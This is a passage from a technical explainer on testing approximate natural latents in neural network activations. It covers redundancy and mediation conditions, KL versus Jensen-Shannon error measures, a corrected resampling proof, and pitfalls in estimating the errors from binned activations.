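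**Attention heads** are the parts of a language model that move information between token positions. They are far fewer than neurons, and each outputs a whole vector, so a single head is more likely than a single neuron to determine a latent. But heads aren't interchangeable. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test that kept only six randomly chosen heads in a small network that classifies sprays of particles. Across 200 random sets of six, the mean score was 0.869, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several sets scored above 0.93 and others below 0.65, so some lacked most of what the task requires.

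**Random blocks of units** have no inherent meaning, but they can be as large as the test requires, and a researcher can redraw them to check whether the result depends on the draw. Like any blocks that receive the whole input, they may share information only through copying. A random split makes this worse because it can put near-copies of the same unit in different blocks, and the latent must then include everything those copies share, however trivial.

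### Why two or three blocks work better than many

Wentworth and Lorell's proven error bound grows with the number of observables, and they recommend chunking, which means grouping many observables into a few blocks. Chunking can't increase either error. A block contains everything its members do, so the uncertainty about Λ given the block is at most the uncertainty given any one member. The mediation error splits into two parts:

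error over single units = error over blocks + dependence remaining within blocks, given Λ

Chunking units into blocks removes the dependence between units in the same block from the mediation error. If a layer has 1,000 units, and each shares 0.01 bits with the units before it in the list once the latent is known, the mediation error over single units is about 10 bits. That could be far more than the latent contains, and most of it may come from dependence between units that would be in the same block.

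The drawback of using blocks is that the latent no longer has to explain any dependence within a block. With a single block, there is no dependence between blocks to explain, so a constant latent passes the test. Large blocks also bring back the problem of trivial latents. The researcher therefore needs blocks big enough to determine the variable of interest but not so big that they determine everything.

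Two blocks are the simplest choice. A third is a useful check because a latent found from two blocks should also be recoverable from the third. Using three blocks also allows for variables that any two blocks determine together but no single block determines alone. For rolls of a die, any split into large blocks gives roughly the same latent, because the rolls are interchangeable. The units of a network are not interchangeable, so researchers should fix the split before the test and then repeat the test with other splits.

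### The diffused redundancy study

The best-known evidence that blocks of units can substitute for a whole layer predates the work on approximate natural latents in networks. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues studied 30 trained image networks, mainly the last layer before the output. They trained a linear classifier to perform a new task using only a random subset of the layer's units, and compared it with a classifier trained on the full layer. They tested five random subsets of each size.

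With 20 per cent of the 2,048 units of a network called ResNet50, accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of images in ten classes, was within 5 per cent of the full layer's. The table shows roughly what share of the units Nanda and colleagues could discard at random while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy:

| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
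|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Different random subsets of the same size gave very similar results, which is why Nanda and colleagues call the redundancy diffused. The redundancy depended on the width of the layer. When they trained a ResNet50 with only eight units in the layer, they needed about 90 per cent of them to come close to full accuracy. The redundancy also depended on the choice of units. Above about 20 per cent of the layer, random units did about as well as the same number of top principal directions, but random weighted sums of all the units did significantly worse.

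This resembles redundancy, with the class label as the latent and random subsets as the observables. The results are given as accuracy, which can be roughly converted to bits. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so the label has 3.3 bits of entropy, and a classifier using one subset is right 90 per cent of the time. By Fano's inequality, which relates errors to entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the label is then at most about 0.79 bits, so the label would be a redund to within that error.

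Nanda and colleagues found that pairs of random subsets, each with 20 per cent of the units of the standard ResNet50, had a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the subsets have a lot in common, but not that any particular variable accounts for it. The researchers did not test mediation, and the image's label would probably fail such a test, because two subsets computed from the same photograph of a dog are likely to share information about its pose and background as well as its breed.

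### What later work adds

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) comes closest to the missing condition. It tests random chunks of the last hidden layer of wide image networks, with 500 samples for each chunk size. Above a certain size, a chunk's test error followed the same law as the error of a full network of that width. One sign of redundancy it gives is that a chunk contains the full layer's information plus statistically independent noise. If two chunks consisted of exactly the same signal plus independent noise, and each was large enough to average the noise away, the signal would be a natural latent. But the evidence comes from linear fits and correlations, which can miss nonlinear dependence, and the paper doesn't give the errors in bits.

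Results for text are more mixed. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues found in 2025 that randomly removing up to half the dimensions of text embeddings, the vectors that represent passages, did little harm to search or classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two models classified text almost as accurately with only eight dimensions, while another, E5-large, lost about 13 points when cut to 128. Removing dimensions hurt search and similarity judgements more than classification. Evidently, dimensions that aren't needed to predict a coarse label may still be needed for finer information.

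Some subsets are also better than others. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) reduced each activation to its sign and searched for the subset of units that best preserved the distribution of sign patterns in the whole layer, measured by a KL divergence. The chosen subsets outperformed random ones of the same size, most clearly when they were small. Some of their test networks suggest why. In these networks, 25 hidden units form five groups of five, and each group roughly copies one unit of a simpler network. Five units drawn at random include one from every group only about 6 per cent of the time, but fifteen do so about 98 per cent of the time. Testing only large subsets would therefore make such a layer look thoroughly redundant.

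Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, provide measures based on bits. For a target Y and n neurons, they define an average degree of redundancy, r, and an average degree of vulnerability, v:

r = Σ I(Xi;Y) / I(X;Y)

v = Σ I(Xi;Y | all the other neurons) / I(X;Y)

If the whole layer determines Y, r equals n only when every neuron determines Y by itself, which is the redundancy condition over single neurons. Under the same assumption, each term in the sum for v is the uncertainty about Y that remains when one neuron is missing. If v is zero, Y satisfies weak redundancy, the looser condition that the latent can still be recovered when any one observable is missing.

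Gutknecht and colleagues applied these measures to small networks that classify handwritten digits, with three layers of five neurons and eight possible activation values per neuron. Vulnerability fell during training, and it fell by a further factor of about 100 in layers where they switched off one random neuron at each training step. Switching off a neuron in such a layer after training reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 per cent in the standard networks. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found that the strength of dropout (switching off neurons at random during training) made almost no difference, perhaps because their layers were already wide enough to be robust.

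The measures are harder to interpret in large layers. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 activations per layer, vulnerability was zero to within numerical error throughout training. But the target was the input image itself, and 2,047 activations would almost certainly be enough to tell the training images apart even if the network had learned nothing. Mediation is untested here too, because Gutknecht and colleagues don't check whether the target explains the dependence between neurons.

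### What unrestricted maps allow

Under the redundancy condition, the functions that recover the latent can be arbitrarily complicated. A 2025 result about a different test shows how much this matters.

In causal abstraction, researchers ask whether a network implements a given algorithm. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the state from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if they replaced the corresponding variable in the algorithm. First they apply an invertible map to the activations, because the network may not store the variable in separate units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm under five assumptions:

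- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The map can then work like a lookup table, which identifies the input from the activations and arranges for whatever output the algorithm requires.

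In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, even when the last assumption fails. The task was to predict the recipient's name in a sentence where one of two named people gives something to the other. With a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100 per cent of the interventions. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. A nonlinear map matched poorly when tested on names absent from its training data.

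Natural latents are slightly less permissive than unrestricted causal abstraction. If two blocks of activations each identify the input, every function of the input can be computed from either block and is therefore a redund over them, so redundancy alone is just as permissive. Mediation rules out nearly all of these functions but leaves the identity of the input, a trivial latent that is the same for a trained network and a random one.

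*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues, in reply to Sutter and colleagues, that a claim about what a network implements is always relative to a class of permitted maps. It proposes judging maps by whether they help to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. One argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use linearly readable information. An argument against them is that some networks don't store information this way. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences can encode a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

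Linearity is not a sufficient safeguard either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found a nearly rotational linear map that made a language model appear to follow this rule. The map joined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. In another model, they found a two-dimensional space that seemed to contain the "carry the one" step in addition, but removing that space lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. A natural latent test doesn't alter activations in this way, so it can't create this illusion, but it also can't show that the network uses the latent it finds.

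### What a test should fix in advance

If we allow only linear maps in the bicycle example, we can recover colour and lighting from the two units, but not m, which records whether they match, because no weighted sum of a and b is correlated with m. Linearity therefore rules out some relabellings, but it doesn't determine whether to use the axes a, b or the axes u, v, since each pair is a linear function of the other. If we prefer sparse maps, which use as few units as possible, we would choose a and b in the first network and u and v in the second. That choice is meaningful only if the units themselves have a special status, as the hidden units of an MLP do.

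A small enough limit on the latent's size in bits prevents it from giving every input a separate label. A 14-bit latent has enough values to label 10,000 photographs separately, but a 3-bit latent has only eight. Limiting the number of dimensions is not enough, because a single real number can encode any amount of information if the map can read it precisely.

The drawback of these restrictions is that a linear test can miss a natural latent that the network stores nonlinearly. A reasonable compromise is to fix a linear map and a maximum size in advance, then report separately whether more flexible maps find anything further. Researchers should also run the same procedure on kinds of input that were not used to fit the map, and on the same network with random weights. A random network may preserve simple properties such as colour, so the useful measure is how much better the trained network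 does with the same map.

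## Choosing the form of the conditions and the error measure

After choosing the observables and a candidate latent, a researcher still has to choose a form of the conditions and a measure of how far they are from holding. Mediation has one standard form, but redundancy has four, and a variable can satisfy one of the four and badly fail another. The usual measure is KL divergence, but one step in the theory fails under it and works under Jensen-Shannon divergence.

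### Weak and strong redundancy

The definition given earlier requires every single observable to reveal the latent, which is strong redundancy. Weak redundancy requires only that someone who is missing any one observable can still work out the latent from the rest. If X−j stands for all the observables except Xj, the conditions are:

- Strong redundancy: H(Λ|Xj) ≤ ε for every j
- Weak redundancy: H(Λ|X−j) ≤ ε for every j

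With two observables, strong and weak redundancy are the same condition, because leaving out one observable leaves only the other. With three or more, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy but not the reverse. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a die rolled 1,000 times, where each roll is an observable, the die's bias satisfies only weak redundancy, because estimating it takes many rolls.

The form of the conditions can change which latent a test finds. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips, and let X3 record whether they match. Any two of these determine the third, so the complete outcome, which carries 2 bits, is an exact natural latent under weak redundancy. Under strong redundancy, only a constant qualifies as a redund, because every pair of observables is independent. The constant isn't a mediator, so there is no exact natural latent. If the observables are chunked into two blocks,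 the natural latent is X3 when X1 and X2 are grouped together, and X1 when X2 and X3 are.

Strong redundancy suits a test with two or three large blocks of units. Weak redundancy is nearly worthless as a test over the single units of a wide layer, because the units left after dropping one usually identify the input. Weak redundancy is more informative with a few blocks that are each too small to determine the latent, provided that all but one of them together can't identify the input.

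### Stochastic and deterministic conditions

Entropy counts everything uncertain about the latent, including noise unrelated to the observables. Conditions that use it are called deterministic. The stochastic versions count only what the missing observables could still reveal. For two observables:

- Deterministic redundancy: H(Λ|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X2) ≤ ε
- Stochastic redundancy: I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε

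With more observables, the stochastic conditions are I(Λ;X−j|Xj) ≤ ε for strong redundancy and I(Λ;Xj|X−j) ≤ ε for weak redundancy. A simple identity connects the two kinds:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the latent's noise, meaning the uncertainty about the latent that remains given both observables. The deterministic error is therefore the stochastic error plus this noise.

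In the two-block table from the start, the block label is an exact natural latent with 1 bit. If we append ten coin flips to the label, all the stochastic errors stay at zero because the flips are independent of X1 and X2. But neither observable gives any information about the flips, so both deterministic redundancy errors rise to 10 bits. Appending ten different flips to the same label would produce a second latent that also passes the stochastic conditions, yet each latent would leave 10 bits of uncertainty about the other. The guarantee that any two natural latents determine each other therefore needs the deterministic conditions.

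In many tests on networks, the two kinds of redundancy error are equal. For example, if Λ is an activation that the network computes from a whole photograph without internal noise, and X1 and X2 are the photograph's two halves, then H(Λ|X1,X2) = 0 and the errors are the same. They differ in two common cases. A variational autoencoder normally adds random noise when it encodes an image, so the two halves don't fully determine the vector it produces. And if the researcher leaves out a strip between the halves so that they don't share an edge, whatever the activation takes from the strip also counts as noise.

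Real-valued activations cause a further difficulty because a real number can have infinitely many digits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the July 2024 post that introduced the deterministic conditions, therefore claims only that a die's bias "to reasonable precision" is a natural latent. Many rolls determine the first few digits of the bias but not the hundredth. If a researcher rounds an activation more finely, each extra binary digit will eventually add about one bit of redundancy error.

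The alternative is to add noise to the activation and use the stochastic conditions. Suppose the activation is Gaussian with variance v given only X1, and the researcher adds Gaussian noise with variance s. The stochastic redundancy error is then ½ log₂(1 + v/s), which is half a bit when v = s. More noise lowers this error but usually makes the latent a worse mediator. The rounding or noise level is therefore part of the latent's definition, and the researcher should choose it before looking at the errors.

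According to the 2024 post, the deterministic conditions have shorter proofs and better error bounds but lose some theoretical tools, notably the construction of a latent by resampling. The stochastic conditions also have a practical advantage, because they require each of X1, X2 and Λ to mediate between the other two, which makes the three variables interchangeable. A researcher can therefore search recorded data for any three variables with this property and treat one of them as the latent.

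### From a stochastic latent to a deterministic one

Such a search would be more useful if finding a stochastic natural latent guaranteed that a deterministic one also exists. This guarantee holds for exact latents, because the block label contains no noise. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent also guarantees an approximate deterministic one, with an error of similar size.

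They announced their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof assumed that every combination of values has a positive probability. They began by resampling the latent, drawing it afresh from its distribution given only one observable, say X2. One redundancy condition then holds exactly. Their earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), appeared to prove that the error of the other redundancy condition would be at most nine times the original error, and the same argument seemed to apply to the mediation condition.

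They then considered the best latents that satisfy the exact condition, those where no change can reduce one error without increasing another. For such a latent, any two values that can occur with the same value of X2 give equivalent predictions, so merging them doesn't increase any of the errors. Merging all such values removes the noise, leaving only one possible value of the latent for each value of X2.

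That autumn Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof, hoping to improve its constant, and found that the resampling step was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell had shrunk all the errors by replacing the latent with a constant most of the time. They had then used an approximation for small errors, which turns KL divergence into an ordinary squared distance. But this approximation requires the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for each value to be close to 1, and shrinking doesn't change that ratio. If one distribution gives a value a probability of 1 per cent and the other gives it 4 per cent, dividing both by a thousand leaves the ratio at 4.

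Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the result itself. Nearly all the probability was on one outcome, and the error after resampling was more than ten times the larger of the two original redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and attributed them to numerical error. Floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, did occasionally give wrong results at such tiny probabilities, so Gillen and Harwood computed the errors with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. They later switched to Mathematica because SymPy had a bug that sometimes lost precision. Further work with Lorell produced examples in which the ratio of the new error to the larger original error has no upper limit.

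### Why resampling fails under KL divergence

A simpler example shows the same failure. Let X1 and X2 each be high about half the time and low otherwise. They agree, except that X1 is high in one in a million of the cases where X2 is low. The latent is a flag that appears in one in a thousand of the cases where X2 is high and never where X2 is low.

X2 gives all the information about the flag that the pair gives, so one redundancy error is zero. X1 is nearly as good, and is misleading only in the rare cases where X1 is high and X2 is low. In those cases the flag can't appear, but a prediction from X1 alone gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance. The resulting KL divergence is small, about 0.0014 bits in each rare case.

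If we now resample the flag from X1, it appears in about one in a thousand of the cases where X1 is high, whatever X2 is, so it can appear in the rare cases. Its true probability in those cases is one in a thousand, but someone who knows only that X2 is low gives it a probability of one in a billion. This millionfold difference adds about 20 bits of error whenever the flag appears, or 0.02 bits per rare case on average. The redundancy error has grown by a factor of about 14. If the rare cases are one in a billion instead of one in a million, the factor is about 21, and it rises without limit as they become rarer.

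The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats this example more gently. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, then draws a value from the chosen distribution. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the mutual information between the value and the choice. It can't exceed 1 bit, the entropy of the choice. In the flag example, resampling only doubles the error under this measure.

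On 31 October 2025 Lorell proved that something similar always happens, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Let ε1, ε2 and εm be the errors of the original latent for redundancy with respect to X1, redundancy with respect to X2, and mediation. If a researcher resamples the latent from X1, the new errors are

0, at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)², and at most (2√ε1 + √εm)²

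None of them can be more than five times the sum of the original three. If the original errors all equal ε, the limits are 9ε, the same factor claimed in the KL version. The proof depends on the square root of JS being a metric, which means that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Lorell could therefore bound the distance from the resampled distribution to the one he wanted by adding up the distances of a few short steps between them. KL divergence lacks this property, so the divergence between two distributions can be far larger than the sum of the divergences along the steps.

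This repaired only the resampling step. The rest of the August proof minimises errors measured by KL divergence, so it doesn't simply carry over.

A weaker result about resampling does hold under KL divergence. Wentworth and Lorell proved, with help from a language model, that if you make the original distribution satisfy both redundancy conditions one after the other, the divergence between the original and the result is at most the sum of the two separate errors. This divergence is averaged over the original distribution, in which the flag never appears in the rare cases, whereas the errors for the resampled latent are averaged over the new distribution, in which the flag does appear in those cases.

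### The proof of August 2026

Gillen and Harwood kept looking for a proof of the original conjecture or a counterexample. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they compare the total error of the best deterministic latent with that of the best stochastic one. For two binary observables, the worst ratio they found was about 1.82. For observables with three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few caused by search failures. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but had no promising method of proof.

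Lorell published a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The models wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that there is a constant C such that, for any distribution of two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]

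Both sides use KL divergence, and the result no longer requires every combination of values to have a positive probability. Lorell's first version had C = 1771, and later versions reduced it to 96. A specific example in another Lean project shows that C can't be lower than about 1.95. There is also a Lean proof for any number of observables. It covers weak redundancy, strong redundancy and everything in between, and its constant depends on the number of observables.

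The theorem proves that a stochastic latent implies a deterministic one, but the constant in its error bound is still large for practical use. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.096 bits. If the stochastic total is 0.05 bits, the bound is 4.8 bits, which may be more information than the latent contains. The numerical searches suggest that the true figure would usually be about 0.1 bits or less. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to construct Γ, so a researcher still has to search for it.

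The sums in the formula also matter, because the deterministic latent may have to accept a larger mediation error to keep its redundancy errors small. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that differ 10 per cent of the time, so that they share 0.531 bits. Let Λ reveal X1 in one case in ten, chosen at random, and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.478 bits, and its redundancy errors are 0.047 bits and zero. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits and no redundancy error, so its total is almost the same. But if we require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as Λ, we rule out the constant, and every other function of the observables has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.469 bits. As Λ reveals X1 less often, the ratio of these errors to Λ's redundancy errors grows without limit.

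Soon after Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell became more than 80 per cent confident that it was fatal for a large part of their theory. But several important results did not depend on the failed step. The theorem that mediators determine redunds, the translation guarantee, and the result that natural latents determine each other all start from deterministic redundancy and use no resampling. The flaw affected claims that the existence of a stochastic latent implies the existence of a deterministic one.

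### KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence

In the discussion of Lorell's repair, one commenter argued that KL divergence is a principled choice because it measures how much worse prediction or compression gets when using the wrong distribution. A system under pressure to predict well should therefore prefer latents with small KL errors. KL divergence also reduces the errors to simple mutual informations and entropies. Lorell wrote that he wasn't sure whether to switch everything to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the new proof has since removed the main reason for switching.

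The 1-bit ceiling is a serious drawback of the Jensen-Shannon divergence for measuring natural latents. Suppose that X1 and X2 are strings of a million random bits, independent except that X2 is a copy of X1 in one case in a thousand. A constant latent explains none of this dependence. Its mediation error is about 1,000 bits under KL divergence but about 0.0005 bits under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because the two distributions being compared differ in so few cases. A test that used only the Jensen-Shannon divergence would therefore accept this latent.

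KL errors can depend almost entirely on a few rare cases, which makes them harder to estimate. A researcher might therefore report both KL and Jensen-Shannon errors, because a large KL error with a tiny Jensen-Shannon error points to strong dependence in a few inputs. But only the KL errors can be used in the guarantee that follows.

### What a small error guarantees

The bound introduced earlier, for a mediator Λ and a redund Λ′, is

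H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy)

With two observables, it takes only a few lines to derive. First split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), which is one redundancy error. The other term is the information Λ′ gives about X1 when Λ is already known. Some of that information is also available from X2, and this part is at most I(X1;X2|Λ). The rest comes from a part of Λ′ that X2 doesn't determine, so it is at most H(Λ′|X2). Adding these bounds gives the mediation error plus two redundancy errors.

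If the mediation error is 0.1 bits and each redundancy error is 0.05 bits, Λ leaves at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The best guess is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy in bits, so someone who knows Λ could guess Λ′ correctly at least 90 per cent of the time.

Under strong redundancy, this bound doesn't grow with the number of observables, because any two of them are enough for the argument. Under weak redundancy, a similar derivation adds one redundancy error for every observable. If each of 1,000 die rolls contributes 0.01 bits, the redundancy errors alone add up to 10 bits, so the bound is useless for a latent with fewer than 10 bits. Chunking the rolls into two blocks avoids this problem.

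With stochastic redundancy, no bound on H(Λ′|Λ) is possible, since Λ′ may contain any amount of noise. If Λ and Λ′ are independent given the observables, the same reasoning instead limits what Λ′ can add to our knowledge of the observables once we know Λ:

I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X2|X1) + I(Λ′;X1|X2)

Whether a given error counts as small depends on how well a trivial latent would do. Harwood points out that two deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 is an exact mediator, and its only error is H(X1|X2), while a copy of X2 has the error H(X2|X1). So for any two observables there is a deterministic latent whose largest error is at most

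min[ I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1) ]

For two fair bits, the mutual information and the conditional entropy add up to 1 bit, so the smaller of them, which is the lowest error among the trivial latents, is at most half a bit. Finding a natural latent "to within 0.5 bits" for such a pair is therefore uninformative, because some trivial latent always meets that bound. By contrast, suppose two strings of 20 random bits share their first ten bits and are otherwise independent. Every trivial latent then has an error of 10 bits, while the shared ten bits are an exact natural latent. Researchers should therefore report the lowest trivial-latent error alongside the errors of any latent they find.

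### Tiny mixtures

The bound compares two latents under the same distribution. Translation can fail when two networks only nearly agree about their data, as the earlier example of noise images showed. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a relatively small KL divergence between two distributions does not guarantee that their natural latents are similar.

The example is a communication channel with a million bits of input, X1, and a million bits of output, X2. The input is completely random. When the channel works, the output is a copy of the input, and when it is broken, the output is random too. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and thinks the probability that it is broken is 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Bob thinks that is the probability that it works.

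For Alice, X1 is a natural latent. It is an exact mediator and determines itself. X2 also determines it unless the channel is broken, in which case a million bits are missing. The remaining error is therefore about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 2⁻³⁰ bits, or about a billionth of a bit.

For Bob, a constant is a natural latent. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is the information he expects the input and output to share. This is a million bits times a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, which is again about 2⁻³⁰ bits.

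So Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, but the KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. If the output matches the input, the observation is about 2⁵⁰ times (a log ratio of 50 bits) as probable under Alice's distribution as under Bob's. If it doesn't match, the ratio is reversed.

Although tiny compared with a million, a divergence of 50 bits is enough evidence to turn odds of a quadrillion to one against into even odds. A single observation would nearly always reveal whose distribution it came from, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is almost 1 bit, its maximum. The example rules out a bound proportional to the KL divergence. With N bits in the channel and a probability δ for the unlikely state, the latents' errors are about Nδ and the KL divergence is about log₂(1/δ), while the latents differ by N bits.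 The difference can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence while the errors shrink towards zero.

The 2024 post suggests using another measure of closeness, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence fails here too. The divergence between a channel that is always broken and one that works in one case in a thousand is about 0.0005 bits. A constant is an exact natural latent for the broken channel. The other channel has a natural latent that equals the message when input and output match and is otherwise blank. This latent has errors of only about 0.011 bits, and it contains about 1,000 bits on average.

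Another suggestion is to require natural latents to be robust to changes in the distribution. If Alice and Bob both construct their latents by resampling, the latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but what each value implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. An addendum from July 2024 proves a general bound for such latents, but the bound grows with the number of variables, and the post calls it mediocre.

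Some commenters doubted that the example was a problem. One compared it to a short scientific paper that decides between two theories of the brain, where a few bits of evidence rightly change how researchers divide up the subject. The same commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the working and the broken channel, with a probability for each, instead of looking for one latent over the mixture. These replies are reasonable if the question is how minds should work, but they don't help a researcher who has only samples and doesn't know which mixture produced them.

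### What a sample can miss

If a researcher records a billion messages from the channel under Alice's distribution, the chance that even one comes from the broken state is less than one in a million. The recordings would look exactly like those from a channel that never fails, so the researcher would report X1 as an exact natural latent. That is almost right for Alice's distribution, but X1 fails as a natural latent if the network later runs on data where the broken state is common.

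The channel is an extreme case, but ordinary sample sizes leave much more room for error. Suppose that a researcher tests 10,000 inputs and finds no error in either condition. At 95 per cent confidence, inputs of some other kind could still make up as much as 0.03 per cent of the population. How much they could add to the errors depends on the size of the variables:

- **Redundancy.** If the latent has eight values, or 3 bits, the unseen inputs can add at most about 0.005 bits to its redundancy error.
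- **Mediation.** If each observable is a block of 1,000 units with 8 bits per unit, the blocks could share up to 8,000 bits in each unseen case. That could add 2.4 bits to the mediation error, nearly as much as the latent contains.

A small latent therefore protects the redundancy condition against rare cases, but not the mediation condition. To protect the mediation condition, the researcher also has to make the observables smaller, by using fewer units or rounding the activations more coarsely, or assume that no such rare cases exist.

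Varying the mixture of inputs also helps. If a latent remains approximately natural as the proportions of different kinds of input change, it is approximately natural for each kind separately. A researcher can over-sample night-time photographs, drawings or corrupted images and compute the errors for each group, so that the average doesn't hide a failure in a rare group. This tests only the kinds of input that the researcher includes.

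## Estimating the errors from recorded activations

A recording of a network's activations is a table with one row for each input and separate columns for block X1, block X2 and the candidate latent Λ. The errors are properties of the distribution that the rows are sampled from, so the researcher has to estimate them from the rows. Overestimating the errors can lead the researcher to reject a natural latent, and underestimating them can lead the researcher to accept a latent that isn't natural. Several common methods underestimate the errors when the blocks are large.

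### The conditions as quantities to estimate

With two observables, each error is the difference between two simpler quantities:

- Mediation: I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2,Λ) − I(X1;Λ)
- Stochastic redundancy: I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1), and the same with X1 and X2 swapped
- Deterministic redundancy: H(Λ|Xj) = H(Λ) − I(Λ;Xj) for each observable

Small differences between large numbers are hard to estimate. Suppose X1 shares 30 bits with X2 and Λ together, and 29.9 bits with Λ alone. The mediation error is the difference, 0.1 bits, but if each estimate may be off by 1 per cent, the estimated difference could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.7 bits.

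The errors are easier to estimate when the latent takes only a few values. The mediation error is then the mutual information between X1 and X2 within each group of inputs that have the same value of Λ, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Testing deterministic redundancy becomes a classification problem, in which the researcher measures how well each block predicts the latent's value.

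### Why noiseless activations break the definitions

Continuous activations have infinite entropy, so the conditions can't be applied to them directly. The usual substitute, differential entropy, uses probability densities instead of probabilities, but it can be negative and it depends on scale. A Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a differential entropy of −1.3 bits. Multiplying the variable by 100 raises this to 5.4 bits without changing its relation to other variables. A requirement such as "at most 0.1 bits" is therefore not meaningful for differential entropy.

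Mutual information doesn't depend on scale, but it is infinite when one continuous variable is an exact function of another. Suppose a temperature varies with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and two thermometers measure it with independent errors of about 0.001 degrees. The average of the two readings has an infinite error on every condition, even though it looks like an excellent latent. The mediation error is infinite because the average and one reading determine the other reading exactly. The stochastic redundancy errors are infinite because the two readings determine the average exactly, while one reading alone leaves some doubt about it.

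The errors become finite if the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the average:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Mediation error | Each redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00007 degrees | 2.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.0007 degrees | about 0 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.007 degrees | 2.3 bits | 0.007 bits |

The same average can pass or fail depending on the amount of noise. If there is too little, the latent still contains details of the two measurement errors, and if there is too much, it no longer accounts for all of the roughly 9.5 bits the readings share.

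### How the choice of bins decided a dispute

Researchers ran into this problem in an earlier debate about information in networks. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that during training, a network's layers first gain information about the input and later lose some of it. They suggested that this loss, which they called compression, explains why networks do well on new data. To get finite numbers, they sorted the activations into bins.

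Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with 4,096 equally likely inputs and 30 bins per unit, and saw the same compression. The units used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and used 100 bins, the ReLU layers showed no compression.

They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and passes the result through tanh. As the weight grows, nearly all the activations end up in the first or last bin, and the binned information falls towards 1 bit. But the exact activation still determines the input, so the true information is infinite throughout. The network doesn't use the bins, and a different set of bins gives a different value.

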